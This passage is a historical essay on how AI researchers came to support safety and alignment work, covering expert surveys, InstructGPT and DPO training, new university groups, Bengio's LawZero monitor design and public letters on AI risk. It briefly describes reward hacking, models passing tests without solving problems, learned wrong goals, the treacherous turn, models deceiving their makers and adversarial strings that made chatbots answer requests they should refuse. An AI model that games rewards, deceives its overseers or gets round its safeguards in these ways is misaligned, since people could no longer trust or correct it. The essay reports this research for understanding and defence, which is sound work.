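Most of the change took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the share hardly moved afterward. The 2022 survey closed in August of that year, so neither the chatbots nor the public warnings of 2023 can explain the rise from about half to 69%. If the 2019 figure is roughly comparable, the rise was complete by then, three years after the first survey. But respondents were asked about priority relative to the present, and there was more safety research in 2023 than in 2016, so a researcher who answered "more" both times may have wanted a good deal more in total the second time.

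Respondents were slower to accept that alignment was urgent. The surveys by Grace and others quoted Russell's argument that a capable machine may do exactly what its designers asked for and not what they wanted. The share who called this an important problem, or one of the most important in the field, was 39% in 2016, 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023. Respondents were also asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in AI. In 2016, only 8% said more valuable or much more valuable and 63% said less, so most agreed with Ng, at least about timing. By 2022, 27% said more and 40% said less.

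Alexander, who disclosed on Slate Star Codex that he was in a relationship with Grace, found the 2016 answers hard to reconcile. He wrote there that 70% of the experts accepted that Russell had identified at least a moderately important problem, but hardly any wanted to treat it as an emergency. He compared them to people who agree that they should give their spare money to the poor but don't. A kinder explanation is that they agreed with both Russell and Ng, and thought the problem was real but nobody could do much about it yet.

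In each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of AI that could do every task better than people would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

### Wording and non-response

The forecasts in these surveys depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every *task* and 2116 for machines able to do every *occupation*, although the two amount to almost the same thing. The 2022 respondents gave a median probability of extinction of 5% when asked about AI in general and 10% when asked only about loss of control, which is one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the higher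 figure for the narrower question suggests that few of them had a settled number in mind.

The question about priority is probably more reliable, because respondents give an opinion rather than estimate a probability. Its weakness is that it defines AI safety broadly. Someone who wants more policy research on the benefits of AI, or more formal verification of software, could answer "more" without believing there is any danger of extinction. The 70% therefore measures support for AI safety in the broad sense of the 2015 open letter.

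Most of the people contacted did not answer. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents had spent less time in the field than a sample of non-respondents (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that the 2019 respondents also had weaker citation records than non-respondents, and that more of them worked at universities. Senior people are therefore under-represented, though in 2016 seniority made no clear difference to respondents' forecasts of human-level AI.

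If 15% of researchers responded in 2023 and 70% of them wanted more safety research, support among all researchers would fall below half only if fewer than about 46% of those who did not respond agreed. A gap that large is possible, but Grace and colleagues took steps to prevent it. They described the survey vaguely in the invitation so that people would not take part because of its subject, and they offered $50 to attract people with no special interest in it. They also looked for signs of bias in who responded and found none large enough to change the results much.

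Critics also questioned the surveyors' motives. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one critic who objected to effective altruism setting the agenda for AI. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that she did not know all her colleagues' beliefs. Open Philanthropy, FLI and Bostrom's institute did support the 2016 survey. Such ties are a reason to check the questions carefully, which anybody can do because the questionnaires are public.

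O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London thought that asking for probabilities of extinction hid the variety of researchers' concerns. In the summer of 2024 they wrote to 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" When they sorted the written answers into categories, malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse with 10%, misinformation with 9% and jobs with 7%. Alignment and control were named by 4%, and existential risk by only 3%.

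This result does not contradict the earlier ones. A researcher may see a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The question allowed only one answer, so it recorded only each person's main concern. The reported response rate of 7.6% also counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while the 4,260 responses analysed came from about 4% of the people invited. Still, the survey is good evidence against the claim that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

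### AAAI in 2025 and familiarity with the arguments

AAAI again examined the future of the field in a March 2025 report led by its outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, who had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference ten years earlier. According to Smith's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026), the report covers 17 topics. Unlike in 2009, AAAI also polled the community and published the results. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, and 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing general intelligence directly.

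The profession's scepticism had narrowed by 2025. The 2009 panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. In 2025 most respondents doubted that one particular method would lead to general intelligence, which leaves open that another method might. Ng's objection still has serious defenders in this narrower form, including Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks, whom Rossi invited to discuss perceptions of AI with Stone and Dietterich. Experts have often underestimated existing methods since 2012, so the 76% should not be very reassuring. The 77% is a sign that the idea of safety as a design requirement had become ordinary, though respondents were offered an unattractive alternative.

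*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, examined how well 111 AI experts knew the arguments they were accepting or rejecting. Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Many did not know specific concepts from AI safety, and the least concerned were the least familiar with them.

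Critics of AI safety research may have read little of it because they find it unconvincing, so reading more would not necessarily change their minds. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9% for human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. This doesn't establish that thinking about the question raised their estimates, because people who were already concerned may have chosen to think about it more. Ignorance also can't explain every case, since LeCun had debated the argument with Russell in public, point by point, and remained unconvinced.

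## Language models and the growth of alignment research in universities, 2020 to 2026

By the end of 2019, public argument had persuaded some AI researchers but not others, LeCun among them. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions, but it often didn't when people asked it to. Getting a capable system to do what its users want is an alignment problem, and this one made a company's product less useful to its customers. Many more academics took up alignment over the next six years, and most of them worked on practical problems of this kind. Much of their work depended on models that only companies could afford to build, and those companies hired several of the professors doing the research.

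### The practical problem in GPT-3

GPT-3 had learned to continue text rather than follow instructions, so a plain request for a translation might fail even though the model could evidently translate. The user had to set up a pattern for it to continue. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal illustrates this with a list of fruit. If a user typed "Strawberry -> Fraise", then "Orange -> Orange", then "Apple ->", GPT-3 would probably add "Pomme". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the methods that companies now use, gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A model trained only to continue text may follow it with a question about the capital of Germany, since lists of questions are common on the web.

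GPT-3 also failed at some tasks because it lacked the ability. It got long sums wrong, for example, whatever examples people gave it. But the fruit list showed the difference between what a machine can do and what it tends to do, which sceptics had found hard to tell apart. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could watch a real program fail to use an ability it had, whereas Russell's robot that cooks the cat was imaginary.

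### How InstructGPT learned from people

OpenAI built InstructGPT by applying to GPT-3 a method that Christiano and others had tried on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps of the training.

About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, some submitted by OpenAI's customers and others written by the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using roughly 13,000 of the prompts.

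The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), which was higher for answers that people ranked higher. The formula was the one from 2017, with written answers in place of video clips.

In the last step the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 customers' prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to increase the average value of

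r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this step, and β is a constant. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier version. For example, if an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3β. This is needed because the reward model has learned only from ordinary answers and may give high scores to strange text that no contractor would like. Without the penalty, training would tend to make the language model produce such text, which is a form of reward hacking.

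The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. On tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did no better on tests of social bias.

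Training the largest version of InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was better value than building larger ones. Some had worried that alignment would impose a "tax" by making models less capable. InstructGPT did get worse on some standard tests at first, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing GPT-3's original kind of training into the last step.

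"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022) acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of a particular group of contractors. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The model hedged when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin, perhaps because OpenAI had told the contractors to reward humility. More seriously, it usually followed harmful instructions. When a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, its better alignment with users made it less safe, and its output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

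### Methods since 2022

OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in nearly the same way. Reinforcement learning is fiddly, however, and in May 2023 researchers at Stanford published a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a given reward, the formula above has its maximum when π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

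r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so the language model's own probabilities can replace the reward model, and training can adjust them directly to fit people's choices. If β is 1, doubling the probability of one answer and halving that of another corresponds to a prediction that people will prefer the first 80% of the time.

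DPO suited universities because it takes less code and computing power. According to Lambert, though, no influential model used it for some months, until people found that it worked much better with smaller training steps.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI saves human labour by having the model criticise and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles, then learn from the results. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, a review from June 2026, points out that such a model's behaviour depends on how good the principles are. Training on preferences is now one stage among several. Since 2024 developers have also put far more effort into training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. This replaces human judges only where a program can do the checking, and a model may still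 learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

### Krueger's account of the change

Krueger, who became a professor at Cambridge in 2021, said in 2026 that he had always been surprised how few AI researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, since it offered the kind of deep problem that scientists usually like. He thinks the field eventually took an interest because alignment methods had become useful, not out of curiosity or fear of extinction. He dates the surge from 2020 and recalls a phase in which students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time. Within a few years, the usual attitude was that alignment was obviously a problem, but not one that threatened humanity.

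He says a second change began in 2021 and intensified in 2022. Professors who had been in AI at least as long as he had began coming to him, seriously worried about human extinction and asking what to do. He adds that far from all professors did this, and that many who did raised the subject cautiously.

Lambert's recollections support the first part of this account but suggest that the change was slower. In Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, he writes that the core of modern training methods was "born in the alignment field". He came to the subject from a doctorate in robotics and built a team to work on human feedback shortly after ChatGPT appeared, which is the practical route that Krueger describes. But he remembers that in 2023 many companies doubted they needed human feedback and thought that imitating good answers was enough.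 Alignment seems to have taken a year or more to become central for researchers outside the leading companies, though Krueger has written that it became central to AI "almost overnight".

The method's usefulness better explains why other researchers adopted it than why its inventors developed it. Christiano and Jan Leike worked on both the 2017 experiments and InstructGPT, and both had been concerned with the long-term alignment problem from the start. Without researchers motivated by that concern, there might have been no useful method for the rest of the field to adopt.

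The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a third reason, besides commercial usefulness and fear. In 2022 he took leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on safety at OpenAI, and he said in a lecture that year that a science needs either experiments or mathematics to reveal its errors. Language models had made experiments possible. His reason is close to the curiosity that Krueger found missing.

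The evidence for the second change is thinner. The change in Nicholas Carlini's views fits the dates. Carlini, a specialist in attacks on machine learning, wrote a long essay called *machines of ruthless efficiency* in 2025, between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, to explain to his former self why he was worried when he had not been five years earlier. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto fits less well. He watched neural networks with growing concern for about a decade, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on how AI might kill nearly everyone. Fear of extinction, rather than the usefulness of chatbots, seems to have drawn him to the subject.

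Surveys of machine-learning researchers only partly support Krueger's account. More of them called alignment an important problem in 2022 than in 2016, as he would predict. But support for prioritizing safety research more had already risen by 2019, before GPT-3 existed, and the median estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change. A minority could have become much more frightened without moving the median, and Krueger was likely to meet that minority because worried colleagues had a reason to seek him out. Krueger (2023) himself wrote that April, in *Facing AI extinction*, that many researchers still played down the danger.

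### New groups in the United States, Britain and China

Several of the new university groups were led by researchers who had worked on AI safety before the rise of language models. Jacob Steinhardt, who had run a summer school with one of FLI's first grants, started his group at Berkeley slightly before GPT-3. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on the off-switch game as a student, moved to MIT in 2021. They and Krueger would probably have studied alignment without language models, but more students now wanted to join them, and they had new systems to experiment on.

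Steinhardt and two colleagues tested Russell's claim that a better optimiser does more damage when its objective is wrong. In one of their simulations, a program controlled some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The program was meant to shorten journeys, but its reward was the average speed of traffic. Small neural networks merged sensibly, while larger ones learned to stop cars on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic fast but left those drivers stuck.

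Krueger and his co-authors found that a program can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. They trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided every obstacle but ran past the coin to the far right. Nothing in its behaviour during training could have shown that it had learned the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell's group has catalogued the weaknesses of human feedback, separating those that better practice could fix from those that need a different method.

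Samuel Bowman, a language researcher, started an alignment group at New York University in 2022 that studied how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. To test supervision methods, the group collected 448 science questions so hard that skilled people from other fields got only 34% right after half an hour or more with web access, while specialists got 65%. Language models have since outscored the specialists, so the situation the questions were meant to imitate is now common.

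David Bau, at Northeastern University, studies what happens inside language models. He and his colleagues fed a model a sentence about a landmark and scrambled the part that named it, then restored the model's internal values a few at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. From this they learned roughly where the model stored the fact. They could then change a small part of the model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and answered related questions accordingly.

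Sharon Li's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison first studied how an image classifier can detect that a picture resembles nothing it has learned, a problem close to Dietterich's "unknown unknowns". Li later moved to language models. Her path from ordinary reliability research to alignment fits Krueger's account.

In China, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University addressed InstructGPT's weakness with harmful instructions. A contractor who sees a dangerous question may not know whether to prefer the helpful answer or the refusal. Yang's group asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained one model to score each. The language model learned to maximise its average helpfulness score while keeping its average harm score below a limit, and the weight on harm rose automatically whenever the model exceeded that limit. Minlie Huang's group at Tsinghua University has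 concentrated on measurement and published more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions on safety in Chinese and English. Most of this Chinese work, like most American work, concerns present models.

### Open weights, computing power and access

Bau could edit a model and Yang could retrain one because the models' developers had released the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run a model privately, look inside it and change it, while a customer of a closed model can only send it text and read the reply.

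Open weights let academics check companies' claims. In *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), researchers at Stanford repeated Anthropic's Constitutional AI training on a small open model from Meta, using direct preference optimization instead of reinforcement learning to save effort. Open weights also let academics find faults in commercial products whose weights they could not inspect. In 2023, a team that included Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon used open models to compute apparently meaningless strings that made the models answer requests they should have refused. Some of the same strings also worked on commercial chatbots.

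Results from small models do not always hold for large ones. The 2022 paper *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* tested whether GPT-3 could remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. The largest version succeeded 38.5% of the time and the two smallest about 1% of the time. A university that could afford only a small model would have concluded that the method did not work.

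The cost of realistic experiments has since risen. Lambert puts the data budget for serious work on human feedback at $100,000 to $1 million, which open groups could not afford. He reports that one experiment on how reinforcement learning scales can take 10,000 to 100,000 hours of graphics processor time. At an illustrative price of two dollars an hour, a single run would cost $20,000 to $200,000, and a study needs many runs. Discussing the training recipes of 2024, he wrote that academic papers were "just scratching the surface" of what companies did.

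Sharing equipment is one remedy. Bau leads a US national project that lets researchers run experiments inside large open models on remote computers. A New York state centre announced in November 2026 will let more than 80 researchers use a shared supercomputing service from their own institutions, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026). Neither arrangement gives researchers the weights of the companies' best models. To find out whether a new closed model would deceive its makers, an academic has to rely on those makers for access or work for them.

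### Moves to companies and joint programmes

Bowman went on leave from New York University to Anthropic, where he has led alignment research. Anca Dragan, one of the founding professors of Russell's centre at Berkeley, went to lead safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Roger Grosse of Toronto has combined his professorship with work at Anthropic. Companies pay experienced researchers several times what universities do, but access may matter as much to people who chose this subject. In July 2026, about a week after winning the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, Tsimerman said he would leave Toronto for OpenAI. His reason, as Nichols (2026) reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, was that the best place to work on safety is inside a machine-learning laboratory.

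Professors who take leave to work at AI companies, or who hold joint posts with them, stay on their university's faculty list, but its doctoral students may be left without a supervisor. These arrangements also make it harder to find senior experts with no ties to the companies. However, a professor at a company can test a method on a leading model within weeks, and some of the results become public.

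Mentored fellowships now provide some of the training that a doctorate would. MATS, a non-profit programme in Berkeley and London, says it has trained more than 450 researchers and that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security. It chooses people who already want such careers, so the figure does not measure how many it drew from other careers. MATS advertises mentors from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from government and from non-profits, but it lists no university.

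MATS funding is generous by academic standards. For early 2027, the programme offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing, or more than $40,000 over about twelve weeks. By comparison, a Canadian grant scheme in 2025 gave each of ten university projects $100,000 for a year, including support for up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs a shorter scheme that pairs students with mentors from companies, think tanks and universities, and has recruited through Oxford's mathematics department.

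Companies also pay for research that stays in universities. They and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Illinois project on the hacking abilities of AI agents and a University of Toronto project on how groups of language models punish one another's misbehaviour.

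### Mathematicians and theorists

Mathematicians need few graphics processors, and since 2025 some mathematics institutes have organised work on AI safety. The University of Sydney held a six-week programme in November and December 2025, after noticing that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but lacked "a clear entry point". Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* lists the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Anthropic's Chris Olah among the speakers. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* in Toronto has advertised two-year research posts in AI safety.

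Much of the Sydney programme was about singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of a network's errors. The set of weights whose error is within ε of the best possible has a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^λ for small ε, where λ is called the learning coefficient. With a single weight w and an error of w², the set has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. The second error curve is flatter around its minimum, and its solution counts as simpler in the theory. Researchers hope such measurements will show what kind of procedure a network has learned, which its outputs alone may not. One speaker cautioned that the theory alone does not explain how a procedure is reflected in the geometry, and another that nobody fully understands why the usual way of estimating λ works on very large networks.

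In September 2026, Tsimerman announced a more ambitious plan as co-founder and scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute near San Francisco. The institute will begin its first full research term in January 2027, with seminars and working groups like those of a mathematics department. It belongs to no university or company and will skip peer review when speed seems to matter more. It seeks "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI risks, according to Hemmadi's *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026). In October 2026, 32 mathematicians at a Harvard meeting recommended lasting partnerships with industry and government, partly to improve AI safety, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

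In *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, an online discussion from 2026, one participant doubted that getting clever people to work on alignment would be enough, and thought that three times all the research of the past two decades would still not come close to solving it. This estimate is a guess, but Tsimerman also says that the right ideas do not exist yet. Mathematicians are used to working without them, but less used to working to a deadline.

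### Safer systems or better products

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that researchers who say they are preventing human extinction are in practice "building a product that people will pay for". InstructGPT is good evidence for this view, because its makers measured success mainly by what contractors preferred on customers' tasks, and a polite, obedient chatbot has obvious commercial value. If alignment made language models profitable, it may also have attracted the money now being spent on building more dangerous ones.

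Ouyang and colleagues anticipated part of this. They admitted that their approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, and that a model which follows instructions better is easier to misuse. They defended it by saying that earlier alignment research had been abstract and that real users showed them what worked and what didn't. They also expected human feedback to be a building block of methods for more capable systems. Their defence is partly persuasive, because researchers learned a good deal about reward hacking from models in actual use that they could hardly have learned from the hypothetical cleaning robot.

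The disagreement is about whether success with today's models is evidence about much more capable ones. Krueger thinks it is weak evidence because of what he calls the assurance problem, which is that developers can see that a model behaves well but cannot yet tell whether it is trustworthy. Training on approval rewards a system for looking good to its judges, and Bostrom's treacherous turn is the case in which a system looks good but isn't. In Interconnects' *"AI alignment" and uncalibrated discourse on AI*, Lambert draws a related distinction, using "alignment" for capturing human values in a machine and "safety" for reducing existential risk.

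University research includes both work that companies would fund anyway and work that they might not. Customers notice at once whether a model follows instructions, so companies would pay for research on that without help from professors. Customers are much less likely to notice whether a model has learned a goal that will fail in new situations, like the program that ran past the coin, or whether its stated reasons are its real ones. Research on those questions is more likely to add something the market would not supply, although companies fund some of it too. Nobody has shown that it would work on a system trying to mislead its examiners.

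In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) argued that developers have too little reason to pay for preventing extinction, because they would bear the cost of something that benefits everyone. If he is right, better methods will not be enough, since companies may decline to use the expensive ones. He spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024. He has since founded a non-profit, Evitable, and turned to public advocacy, including an appearance on the podcast For Humanity to explain why he thinks research alone won't avert the danger.

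## Warnings by senior researchers from 2023 and the public funding that followed

Krueger was one of several professors who made the argument publicly. The most famous were Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who had built AlexNet with two of his students, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. They and Yann LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio said publicly that they had underestimated the danger from AI, while LeCun did not change his view. Over the next three years governments and foundations put much more money into safety research, though the first large American programme had begun before any of the warnings.

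### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Bengio had signed the 2015 open letter, but at the time he mainly worried about people who believed the claims of extreme danger. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he published in August 2023, gives the fullest account of what changed his mind. He had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood the argument, but he went on with his own research, "somehow looking the other way". He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries off. He also assumed that it would work so differently from existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. Andrew Ng had made much the same argument when he compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

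When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language, which he had not expected. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning. Bengio had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some ingredient for this kind of reasoning, and he had spent more than two years on a method that might supply it. Yet OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

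He expected progress to continue past that point and used an argument from Hinton to explain why. People can pass on what they know only by speaking or writing, and speech carries about 39 bits per second. Computers can share what they learn many orders of magnitude faster, so many of them can learn in parallel and pool the results. Even a machine that used only the principles of human intelligence would therefore soon know more than any human.

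None of this makes a machine more likely to have the wrong goals. ChatGPT changed Bengio's estimate of the time available, which removed his main excuse for setting Russell's argument aside. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

He also thought the change had been hard for emotional reasons, because researchers like to believe that their work does good and it hurts to consider that it might be destructive. TIME reported that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral" and that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He wrote that he often thought of his grandson, who was 20 months old, and admitted that his judgement was probably biased too. His account is better evidence than most accounts of a changed mind, because he wrote it within months and describes a slow change. Early that May, some weeks after he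 signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development, AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* still listed him among those who did not quite agree with Hinton.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun

Hinton's earlier doubts had been mainly about how soon the danger would come. In the 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, he told Khatchadourian that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. He said he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", echoing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb.

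In early May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google. Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, reports that Hinton, then 75, gave his age as part of the reason. He had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he had long believed neural networks were inferior to brains and that machines might need up to 50 years to outsmart people. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, the same as Bengio's.

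Hinton pointed out that language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person. He suspected that the procedure for training neural networks was a better way to learn than whatever the brain does. The comparison favours the machine, however, since a model trains on more text than anybody could read in many lifetimes. Hinton nevertheless went further than Bengio did that spring, telling a conference that people who took the existential risk seriously, as he now did, might find it "quite sensible to just stop developing these things" (AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi*).

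Hinton had retired from teaching, and he has contributed mostly by giving interviews and signing letters. Sharing the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics brought him a larger audience. He has not started a safety laboratory, so his influence on universities has been indirect. A doctoral student who wanted to work on alignment could now cite the best-known person in AI if a sceptical supervisor said that only outsiders were worried.

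LeCun had used the same systems and was not alarmed. He thought larger language models would not reach human-level intelligence because they had too little understanding of the physical world and too little ability to plan. He also repeated his old argument that intelligent machines would have no wish to dominate anyone. Fortune (2026) reports that he does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. Bengio could agree with that and keep many of his fears, which concern later systems. They mainly disagree about whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 were a large step towards those later systems, and in 2022 Bengio would have been closer to LeCun's view. In late 2025 LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to build a different kind of AI that learns how the world works.

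### LawZero

Bengio reorganised his research around the problem. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal with a technical team of more than 15, to build what he calls Scientist AI. LawZero (2025) describes it as a system that learns to understand the world but not to act in it, and that answers questions truthfully and shows its reasoning. Scientist AI could be used to guard other systems by estimating the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm. Software would block the action if the probability was above a set limit.

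The idea descends from the monitoring modules that Bart Selman described in 2015. A system with no goals of its own has no reason to resist being switched off or to mislead its makers, but it is hard to establish that a powerful predictor has no goals, since it may have learned unintended ones in training. In July 2026, Bengio's group announced a mathematical framework to address this problem in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Even a sound proof would apply only to systems built according to its assumptions. Companies would also have to choose to use such a guard even though it would sometimes stop their agents from finishing a job.

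Bengio has become more hopeful. He told Fortune in January 2026 that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier because he had no idea how to fix the problem. He credited his new confidence to a line of thinking at LawZero rather than a single breakthrough. He is inclined to think well of his own programme, but he has also said publicly that his previous one might be a mistake.

LawZero started with US$30 million from donors such as Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and FLI. The total was above US$35 million by the time the Gates Foundation joined them, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Governments then became the main source. In a joint declaration of February 2026, Canada and Germany had named LawZero as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch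 Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). That September they promised it C$300 million (Soltys, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026), though LawZero (2026) gives the amount as "up to" C$300 million. The money is meant to pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing equipment in Canada.

Bengio founded both LawZero and Mila, the Quebec AI institute that incubated it. Many of LawZero's researchers have ties to Mila, but the two organisations are separate. Bengio, the best-known academic to take up AI safety since 2020, has therefore put his largest project outside the university system, where he can hire engineers and buy computing power on a scale that few departments could manage.

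### Four public statements

Between 2023 and 2025, senior academics put their names to four prominent texts on AI risk. The table also includes the 2015 letter for comparison.

| Date | Text | Request | Worst outcome named | Academic support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Open letter on robust and beneficial AI | More research | "Potential pitfalls" | Leading AI professors, including sceptics |
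| March 2023 | Pause letter | A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Loss of control of civilisation | More than 1,500 professors by 31 March |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Global priority for reducing the risk | Extinction | Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others among more than 350 signatories |
| May 2024 | Article in *Science* | A third of AI research budgets for safety, and binding regulation | Extinction | 24 of 25 authors at universities |
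| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A conditional prohibition | None in the statement itself | Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao among many non-scientists |

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and others. They described companies as caught in an "out-of-control race", a phrase that Mila, Bengio's institute, repeated in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The request that a few companies stop something was much harder to agree to than the 2015 signatories' request that researchers do something extra. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that other AI research could continue. It also admitted that pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked, though FLI then checked the most prominent names.

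Many of the genuine signatories did not expect a pause. For a course project, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports that almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month halt and that a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse some passages warned of. Moshe Vardi, a Rice University computer scientist, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Respondents signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power. The sample is small, and those who replied may have been the most eager to explain themselves. Still, the study is good evidence that the 1,500 professors who signed cannot simply be counted as believers in human extinction, and the same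 applies to the signatories of 2015.

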